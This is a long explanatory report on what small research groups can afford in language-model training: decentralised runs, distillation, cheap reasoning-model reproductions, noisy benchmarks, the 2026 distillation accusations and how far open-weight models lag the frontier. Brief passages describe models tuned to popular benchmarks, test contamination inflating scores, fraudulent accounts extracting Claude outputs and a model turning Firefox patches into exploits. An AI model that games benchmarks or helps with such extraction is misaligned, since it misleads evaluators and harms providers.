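A home connection can handle the last of these. Downloads are larger because each site needs the changes from up to 19 others, which total up to 37 gigabytes.

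Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing for 94.5 per cent of the time. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained with an earlier version of the method, reached 82.1 per cent with a model a seventh of the size. But Covenant's 70-second figure doesn't fit the connection speeds given with it, because downloading 37 gigabytes at 500 megabits a second takes 10 minutes. The numbers agree if the 500-megabit limit applied to each of a site's eight GPUs, but if it applied to the whole site, the chips would have been busy only about 60 per cent of the time.

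The 94.5 per cent figure also leaves out two larger losses. The B200s ran at about 21 per cent of peak speed while they were computing. The run also discarded some of the sites' work. Anyone with the hardware could join, so a validator program tested the submitted changes and selected up to 20 sites in each round. On average, 24.4 sites took part and the model used the work of 16.9, so nearly a third of the work was wasted. Some of that waste came from letting strangers join, and universities that trust each other could avoid most of it.

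The method seems to do little harm to the model's performance. LLM360 trained K2 in one data centre with about 15 per cent more compute than Covenant-72B, and K2 scored higher on four of seven tests and lower on three. The models were trained on different data, so the comparison is only rough. In controlled experiments, Google's team got results comparable to those of ordinary training.

The main limitation is scale. Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, a seventh of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶. Reaching 10²⁶ in the same 80 days would take about 28,000 B200s. If each site had eight of them, it would have to download changes from about 3,500 other sites. That is 7 terabytes a round, which would take more than a day at 500 megabits a second. *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each site exchange selected parameters with only some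 of the others, which would reduce these downloads.

Linking a few medium-sized clusters is more practical. Five universities with 500 H100s each could deliver about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, assuming 40 per cent utilisation and the loss of time that Covenant reported. That would exceed any of the seven runs in the table, but all five would have to give up their clusters for more than three months. Joining Covenant was not cheap, since each site needed at least eight B200s, which cost about $1,800 a day to rent at November 2026 prices.

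Training spread across sites can also use spare time on existing machines. CHTC's *Breaking the GPU Bottleneck* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison split training into small jobs and ran them at 13 sites. It doesn't give the size of the models, so it provides little evidence about large language models. Ordinary distributed training methods are slow even with small models. In Rao's tests on a free academic network, four older GPUs in two machines at the same site achieved at best 8.7 trillion operations a second on a GPT-2 model, far less than one H100.

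Large labs can use scattered training too. Google's newer version lets each cluster continue when another fails. In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, dividing them into 16 independent groups raised the share of time spent on useful work from 40 to 86 per cent. Scattered training helps small research groups pool their chips, but it doesn't give them an advantage over large labs. It also makes big runs harder to monitor. Prime Intellect itself used a single cluster for Trinity Large.

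### How small runs fail

Many groups choose a model that is too large for their data. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a hospital with 10 billion tokens of medical text has enough to train a model with 500 million parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would need 140 billion tokens, and repeating the hospital's text 14 times to reach that total would make the model start to memorise it. The hospital could add general text, but then someone else's pretrained model might be enough. Covenant-72B also fell short of the rule, with 15 tokens per parameter, but not by enough to do much harm.

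Untested settings are more expensive because their faults may not appear until the full run. Tests on tiny models are cheap and still useful for choosing between many options, such as data mixtures. But the learning rate, numerical precision and balance between experts need a second test on the full-size model, with the software and data of the real run. A team should also decide in advance what would make it stop a run, because the discarded Apertus run and the first Trinity runs both looked acceptable for a while by some measures.

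Groups tend to spend only what is left after pretraining on post-training, and that may be nothing if the pretraining run was difficult. The first reinforcement learning runs for Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. Ai2 then continued the best run for 21 days to make Olmo 3.1, which took only about 8 per cent of the GPU-hours used up to the first release. A group that rents a cluster for 100 days could reserve the last 15 or 20 for post-training, and pretrain on fewer tokens if it falls behind schedule.

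## Starting from an existing model: reinforcement learning and distillation

A group that downloads an open-weight model pays only for post-training, because another company has already paid for pretraining. Small teams that want a reasoning model usually take this route. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) lists 21 open-weight reasoning models, all built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family.

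### What the download saves

Two models with 32 billion parameters show the size of the saving. Ai2 trained Olmo 3.1 32B from scratch on 6.1 trillion tokens. To distil R1 into Qwen2.5-32B, DeepSeek used 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens and made two to three passes through them, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Three passes come to

804,745 × 5,355 × 3 = 12.9 billion tokens.

The models are the same size, so their compute is proportional to their tokens, and Olmo took about 470 times as much compute as DeepSeek's model. The 6N rule gives 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP for DeepSeek's model, or about 1,700 H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. That would cost $4,800 at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per H100-hour. At the same price, the 56 days on 1,024 H100s that Ai2 needed for the first Olmo 3 release would cost $3.8 million.

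DeepSeek used another 5,000 GPU-hours to create the examples, which brings the total to about $18,000. This excludes the much higher cost of developing Qwen2.5 and R1, which other groups can download for free.

Reinforcement learning on a downloaded model saves less compute. Turning V3's base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5 per cent of the total for both models, so a group that repeated only that stage would need about a twentieth of the GPU-hours.

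### The cheap reproductions of early 2025

Four projects attracted attention in early 2025 because each seemed to produce a reasoning model for a few thousand dollars or less. TinyZero and DeepScaleR used reinforcement learning with an automatic checker, while Sky-T1 and s1 used distillation.

*TinyZero* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied R1-Zero's method to small Qwen2.5 models, training them only on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* reported that the team claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot, but Pan had claimed only to have reproduced R1-Zero "in the CountDown game". TinyZero showed that the method works at small scale, but its models can solve only one kind of puzzle and are not a substitute for R1.

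NovaSky, a team at Berkeley, released Sky-T1 shortly before R1 came out, aiming to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. According to NovaSky's *Sky-T1*, the team collected answers from QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and discarded the wrong ones. It then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the rest in a consistent format. Three to four thousand maths problems were enough to reach 43.3 per cent on AIME, but the score fell to 36.7 per cent when the team added programming examples. Harder maths and programming problems restored it. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters improved only modestly.

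Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used even less data in *s1*. They had Google's Gemini answer 59,000 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on those 1,000, but choosing examples at random or by a single criterion lowered the AIME score by about 30 per cent on average. Nearly half of the selected answers were wrong, so the examples probably taught the model to work through a problem at length, using mathematics it had already learned in pretraining.

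The s1 team also made the model think longer. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, the software blocked the end-of-thinking marker and added the word "Wait". This raised the AIME score from 50.0 to 56.7 without further training, but it makes every answer more expensive to generate.

Luo, Tan and colleagues built DeepScaleR by applying reinforcement learning to the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. They estimated that copying R1's procedure directly would take at least 70,000 A100-hours even at that size. Instead, they started with a short limit on answer length and raised it twice, to 16,000 and then 24,000 tokens. This reduced the total to 3,800 A100-hours.

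| Project | Started from | Data | Chips | Cost | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Countdown puzzles | 2 GPUs | Under $30 | – |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples from QwQ | 8 H100s for 19 hours | About $450 | 16.7 → 43.3 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 16 H100s for 26 minutes | About $19 (calculated at $2.74 an hour) | 26.7 → 56.7 |
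| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,000 maths problems | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | 28.8 → 43.1 |

Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, these figures cover only the final runs. The figures for Sky-T1 and s1 also leave out the cost of generating the examples, and none of the four includes salaries.

### Noisy tests

Sky-T1 and s1 started from the same model, but the two teams reported different AIME 2024 scores for it, 16.7% and 26.7%. The test has only 30 questions, so the gap is three questions.

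Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how unstable such scores are by running nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which words a model picks. The scores had standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Moving one model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests.

They then retested published models under identical conditions. The table gives some of their results, averaged over ten runs.

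| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Starting point | 28.7 | 22.3 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting point | 12.3 | 7.3 |
| s1.1, 7 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 19.0 | 21.0 |
| OpenThinker, 7 billion parameters | Distillation from R1 | 30.5 | 26.0 |

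Open-RS's reported gains of 10 to 15 per cent disappeared in the retest. DeepScaleR's improvement shrank from 14 points to 8. Even so, DeepScaleR was the only project that applied reinforcement learning to a distilled model and showed clear gains across the tests. Distilled models also did better than the models they were trained from on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer and so less likely to have been in the training data.

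Reinforcement learning on base models, which have had no post-training, produced real gains, but these were usually smaller than the gains Alibaba had already achieved by post-training the same models. Open Reasoner Zero was an exception and beat Alibaba's version on five of the six tests.

The comparison favours distillation because a distilled model benefits from all the reinforcement learning that went into its teacher. But a small group with access to a good teacher has the same advantage, so distillation is the safer first choice.

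Some papers also overstated their gains by using starting scores that were too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the starting scores in reinforcement learning papers and both Alibaba's official figures and the retest results. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a good prompt, which costs nothing.

### Why random rewards worked on Qwen

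In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned rewards at random, regardless of whether the answers were correct. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when rewards went to correct answers. Random rewards often gave no gain with Meta's Llama 3 and Ai2's OLMo 2.

If random rewards produce most of the improvement, a Qwen model's higher score is weak evidence that a new training method works. Researchers have offered several explanations for why random rewards improve scores.

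Qwen2.5-Math often writes out a program as part of its reasoning, without running it, and this habit helps it get maths problems right. When the model was trained with random rewards, the share of answers with such code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's cap on each update, which they say favours whatever the model already tends to do.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many of the MATH-500 test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of each problem, the model filled in the rest correctly for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. The usual prompt format also lowered Qwen's starting score, and much of the apparent gain from training came from adapting to it. On a new test that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

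But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Chen (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argues that random rewards can help even when the tests aren't contaminated, and that the effect also occurs in models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of OLMo 2 with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the string. The instruction seems to bring out behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates then reinforce it.

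*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. It also reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. A team testing a new method can check its results by using problems newer than the model, repeating the experiment on a second model family, and including a run with random rewards. The extra runs may double or triple the cost, but without them the team can't tell whether its method caused any improvement.

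### How much distillation saves

In distillation, a weaker model (the student) trains on complete worked solutions from a stronger one (the teacher), whereas a model in reinforcement learning has to find solutions by trial and error. Developers who have the teacher's weights can also train the student to match the teacher's output probabilities, as DeepSeek did for V4, but customers of a closed model usually can't see these probabilities.

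DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compares the results by size:

| Model | Base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| 14 billion | Qwen2.5 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| 7 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5-Math | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

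Going from 32 to 14 billion parameters lowers the AIME score by only 3 points, while going from 7 to 1.5 billion lowers it by 27. The smallest model has little of the knowledge needed for GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score about 25 per cent, but it still solves most of the MATH-500 problems. Small students seem to learn how to work through problems much more easily than they learn facts, although these results exaggerate the difference because the two smallest models started from a version of Qwen that specialises in maths.

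The 32-billion-parameter model needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. But it has a twentieth of R1's total parameters, so it fits on one or two GPUs instead of two machines.

To estimate the saving, Epoch AI asks how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match a distilled one. The answer is several times more for GPQA Diamond and several orders of magnitude more for MATH. For broad ability, the evidence is weaker:

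- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so a factor of six is an upper limit.
- People who compared answers from GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56 per cent of the time. But OpenAI's mini models do noticeably worse at recalling facts.

Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation gives a several-fold saving across a broad set of skills. The saving can be much larger on a narrow skill. Epoch AI doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same range of abilities. It also warns that developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, so a group should test them on its own tasks.

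### The cost of reinforcement learning at scale

Large labs spend far more on reinforcement learning than the $4,500 that DeepScaleR cost. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75 per cent as much compute as V3's pretraining. OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

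Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, wanted to forecast the results of long reinforcement learning runs from short ones, as developers already do in pretraining. They used over 400,000 hours on GB200 chips, mainly with a model of 8 billion parameters. At the late-November price of a similar chip, the B200 ($9.52 an hour), the study would cost $3.8 million. Adjusted for the chips' peak speeds, it used more than a third as much chip time as V3's final run.

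They fitted the share of problems a model solves to the curve

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where R₀ is the score before training, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a run achieves half of the gain at C_mid, 80 per cent at four times C_mid, and 90 per cent at nine times. The score on a fixed set of problems therefore levels off.

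Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run, and it closely predicted the score at 100,000. The test problems were similar to the training problems, so this result is weaker evidence of how well a model will do on unrelated tasks.

Some design choices raised the ceiling. For example, calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Others, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones, which is a problem for groups that can afford only short runs. The initial comparisons took about 4,000 GPU-hours each ($38,000) and the later ones 16,000 ($152,000). Khatri and colleagues acknowledge that research on this scale excludes most academics. But they published their recipe, so a small group can use it without repeating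 the comparisons.

Training agents, which take many steps and use tools to complete a task, adds the cost of building the tasks. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 61,000 H100-hours of experiments. Generating tasks took another 3,500 GPU-hours and $2,800 in fees for closed models. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, the total is about $180,000. The largest group of experiments had 324 runs, which averaged about 100 GPU-hours, or $270, each. A university group can therefore afford individual runs with small models, but its total cost depends on how many runs it needs. The study's largest validation run used a 14-billion-parameter model, so its total is weak evidence of what large labs spend on their agents.

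### The 2026 distillation accusations

Whether DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models was still unresolved when Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
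|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. It also says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would provide the kind of examples s1 used.

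The accusation is specific, but Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with all three companies and uses the case to argue for restrictions on chip sales to China.

The number of exchanges also matters. Epoch AI guesses that MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that length, DeepSeek's exchanges would total about 1.2 billion tokens, roughly a quarter of what it used to distil R1 into Qwen. That much data could improve particular skills but can't explain DeepSeek's models as a whole. MiniMax's total is large enough to make a real difference to post-training.

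DeepSeek's published statements about its data mainly concern pretraining, so they don't settle Anthropic's accusation, which concerns material for post-training. A model's behaviour is also poor evidence of distillation. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned this from AI-written text on the web.

The dispute then spread to governments. In July, the White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to technical innovations in Moonshot's Kimi K3 (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). In September, several US agencies issued a joint advisory. China's Ministry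 of Commerce called the allegations groundless, described distillation as common practice worldwide and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper). Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

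The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". The disagreement is about permission. Fortune (2026) described the alleged violation as one of "corporate law", but Anthropic alleged in its post a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions.

Small groups can breach such terms too, even if they pay for every token. Open models avoid most of this risk if their licences allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which places almost no limits on use. A group can run an open teacher model on its own or rented chips, so no model provider can close its account.

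### If large labs stop sharing

Anthropic's measures against distillation may also affect honest users. It has tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because distillers exploited these routes most often. It is also developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training other models.

Large labs could also keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which Epoch AI lists as one of the limits on catching up by distillation. Followers could still distill older models, but the resulting models would inherit those older models' abilities, so followers would have to do more reinforcement learning of their own, at much higher cost.

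A shortage of open weights would do more damage to small groups, since they would lose the base model as well as the teacher. Epoch AI sees signs that Alibaba, whose Qwen models are the starting point for many projects, is moving towards closed releases. Meta has also retreated from its commitment to open models, although it says it will eventually release open versions of its next generation. Baidu did the opposite after R1 and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model.

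Nobody can recall weights already downloaded, so existing models would remain usable but gradually fall behind newer ones. Groups could also build on Olmo or Apertus, as long as those projects keep their funding.

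## Judging how far behind the frontier a small group ends up

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are about three to six months behind the best closed ones, but they come from companies much larger than a small research group. Models that small groups pretrained themselves were roughly one to three years behind the frontier when they were released. A small group that adapts a larger company's open-weight model starts with that model's lag and falls further behind while it works.

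### How to measure lag

Lag is the time between the first model to reach a given score and a later model that matches it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The count for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro goes like this:

1. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026. The model scores 337.
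2. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, on 1 September.
3. The lag at release was therefore 64 days.

By 3 December, 29 days later, Kimi was still the best open-weight model, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scores 323. It was 175 days behind when Amazon published its weights on 1 December, and 177 days behind by 3 December. The best closed model at that point, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 368.

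A model's lag is shortest on the day it comes out. If no better open-weight model appeared for 90 days after Kimi's release, the lag would rise from 64 days to 154 and average 109. Two lag figures are comparable only if both are measured at release or both are measured as of today.

The frontier also moves in steps, so small differences in lag between two models mean little. Kimi would have had the same 64-day lag with any score above the previous closed leader's and no higher than Fable 5.1's. With a score just below that range, its lag could have been weeks or months longer.

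### Why the measures disagree

By Raschka's count, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the frontier when it was released on 20 January 2025. OpenAI had released o1-preview 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which also combines many benchmarks, gives a different figure. Epoch AI scores R1 at 139.9, above o1-preview (136.0) and below the full o1 (142.8). OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, so on this index R1 was only 46 days behind. The uncertainty ranges for R1 and o1-preview overlap, so we can't tell from the scores which figure is right.

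Lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, used the institute's own tests and found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months for two recent models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged one of those two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

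| Test | Date | Open-weight model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Index | January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | Raschka |
| ECI | October 2025 | Average of the leaders | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| ECI | January to May 2026 | Average of the leaders | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | Open-weight models | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
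| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

One likely reason lags are longer on specialised tests is that followers tune their models to the popular benchmarks, which make up much of a general index. A short lag on a general index may not carry over to a group's own task, so the group should measure lag on that task if it can.

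Estimates also differ on whether the gap is shrinking. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each. It finds that open-weight models took half as long in each era as in the previous one to match the closed model that started that era. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag, meanwhile, rose from three months to four. Both can be true, because the leading labs have usually released better models by the time open-weight models match the first one of an era.

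A model behind the frontier can still be good enough for a particular task. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

### Where small groups' own models rank

Neither leader in Raschka's comparison comes from a small group. Amazon is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power, and Moonshot has raised far more than tens of millions of dollars.

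Few models by small groups have a score on either index. Epoch AI's data include Tülu 3 70B, which Ai2 and the University of Washington built on Meta's Llama, but no ECI score for it. The nearest substitute is to compare a model's scores on individual tests with those of models whose release dates are known.

Trinity scored 63.3 per cent on GPQA Diamond in early 2026, below the 71.5 per cent that R1 had scored a year earlier. R1 was then 46 to 130 days behind the best closed models, which suggests that Trinity was at least 13 to 16 months behind. More post-training would probably have shortened the lag.

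Covenant-72B, released in March 2026, scored only slightly higher on MMLU than Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023. GPT-4 came out four months earlier than that, in March 2023, and scores 126 on the ECI, against 113 for Llama 2 70B. Covenant was therefore about three years behind the frontier, if its MMLU score is a fair guide to its general ability.

Groups that start from somebody else's weights lag the frontier by much less. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that fit on one consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier, and even a professor's lab can adapt models of that size. A start-up with enough chips could adapt a much larger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it had downloaded the weights on release day and spent two months on post-training, it would have finished about four months behind on general ability and possibly ahead on the skill it trained for.

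A well-informed group could also train a better model than Trinity from scratch. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, 4,000 H100s could supply that in about six weeks, at a cost of about $11 million at October 2026 prices. Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 with an ECI score of 148.2. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, so Kimi K2.5 was at least 173 days behind. A small group could match that only if it already had Moonshot's methods, data and experience, so a lag of six months is close to the best it could hope for from a single run of that size.

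### Two rates of falling cost

People who expect small groups to catch up often cite how fast AI is getting cheaper. These arguments use two different rates, only one of which is about training.

The price of using a model falls faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the price falls 13-fold a year. A score of 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary a lot by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell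 24.5-fold a year on MATH-500 but only 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

The slower rate is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which reduces the training compute developers need to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates this gain at about sixfold a year. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an earlier estimate of threefold.

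The price of using a model can fall while the cost of training it rises. If a developer halves a model's size and trains it on four times as much text, each answer takes half as much computation, but training takes twice as much. Developers have moved in this direction, and Epoch AI finds that recent open-weight models used about 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. Distillation has a similar effect, because someone must first pay for a large teacher model to produce a small one that is cheap to run. Prices also include profit, and Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors match it.

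### When $5 million will buy what $100 million buys today

If training efficiency improves by a factor of g each year and computing prices stay the same, the wait until a $100 million capability costs $5 million to train is

t = ln(100 ÷ 5) ÷ ln(g)

At sixfold a year, this takes 1.67 years, or about 20 months, and the large labs keep spending more in the meantime. The last two columns assume that the record cost of a training run keeps doubling each year, starting from $100 million.

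| Yearly efficiency gain | Wait until $5 million is enough | Leader's run by then | Leader's run ÷ $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold (earlier estimate) | 33 months | $660 million | 132 |
| 4-fold (Amodei's figure) | 26 months | $450 million | 89 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 20 months | $320 million | 64 |

A planner who used the 13-fold rate by mistake would expect to wait only 14 months. The wait also depends on hardware prices. Barnett cites an estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, which would shorten the 20-month wait to about 17 months. But the rental price of an H100 rose by about 60 per cent in the year to October 2026. If it kept rising at that rate, the wait would grow to 27 months.

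The ECI shows roughly how far the frontier moves in that time. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 136.0 in September 2024, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, 19 months later. That 23-point difference is almost three times the average gap between open-weight and closed models. So by the time the small group finished its $5 million model, the leaders would be about as far ahead of it as GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead of o1-preview.

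The same assumptions give a formula for the lag itself. If the leaders double their spending each year and everyone's methods become six times as efficient, the frontier's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, and

lag in years = ln(leader's spending ÷ group's spending) ÷ ln(12)

A group that spends a twentieth as much as the leader on its final run is 14.5 months behind, which is close to the estimate for Trinity. If it spends the same amount a year later, the leader's run costs 40 times as much and the lag is nearly 18 months. Better methods don't shorten the lag here because the leaders use them too. The group has to double its budget every year to keep the lag constant. Epoch AI similarly suggests that Chinese companies stayed a fairly steady distance behind the American leaders because the ratio between their computing budgets probably hadn't changed much.

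This model is optimistic for a small group because it assumes the group learns of every new method immediately, but large labs keep many of their methods private.

### Can efficiency close the gap?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers three ways for a company with a tenth of a leader's compute to keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and distilling their models. Each helps only if it benefits the smaller company more than the larger one, because the tenfold gap remains if both become twice as efficient.

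Epoch AI thinks the large labs probably find new methods faster than smaller companies. The large labs can test more ideas and pay their researchers more, and OpenAI and Google developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Smaller companies might invent more, however, because a shortage of compute pushes them to look for savings and a failed experiment costs less on a small run.

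Copying works, but it takes time and is often incomplete. Academics imitated AlphaFold 2 within seven months using about half as much compute, but their system scored 80.3 on one measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold's 90.2. Large labs can copy small groups too, and open-weight models are the easiest to learn from. Epoch AI cites an economics paper in which a firm's market value rose by 2 to 3 per cent when other firms working on similar technology increased their research by 10 per cent. An effect of that size doesn't suggest that copying can replace nine tenths of a computing budget, although market value isn't a measure of ability.

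Distillation clearly favours followers, but its estimated several-fold saving is smaller than the tenfold gap in compute. Epoch AI thinks companies with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully make up the difference, though it doesn't rule it out, especially if there is another breakthrough like reasoning models. In Epoch AI's data, R1 scored slightly higher than GPT-4.5 (139.9 against 137.7) with about a hundredth of the estimated training compute. It did so because it is a reasoning model and GPT-4.5 isn't, but OpenAI had invented that technique.

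Anthropic has about 800 times the resources of a small group. If distillation saved the group a factor of five, the gap would still be 160-fold.

### How little compute an innovation can need

The best evidence on the other side comes from Barnett, who catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible on eight H100s, and about half would have fitted within the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Nine took negligible compute, mostly because they produce the same results as an older method more efficiently and so need only a short test.

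The H100-hours below are calculated from Barnett's FLOP estimates at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Innovation | What it does | FLOP | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ | 6 |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 12 |
| Transformer | Basic design of nearly all current language models | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 28 |
| RMSNorm | Keeps values inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 96 |
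| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 437 |

All five together come to about 580 H100-hours, or $1,600 at the October 2026 price. A professor's lab could afford that.

Discovery costs more than these figures suggest. Papers seldom report failed experiments, and Barnett didn't count later work showing that the methods still worked in large models. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and everything that closed labs haven't published. Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need 10²⁴ FLOP, about $1.9 million at the October 2026 price, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A start-up could pay for one or two such projects but not for dozens.

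Barnett's results are consistent with Epoch AI's conclusion, because a small group can invent an important method, but once the group publishes it, every large lab can use it too.

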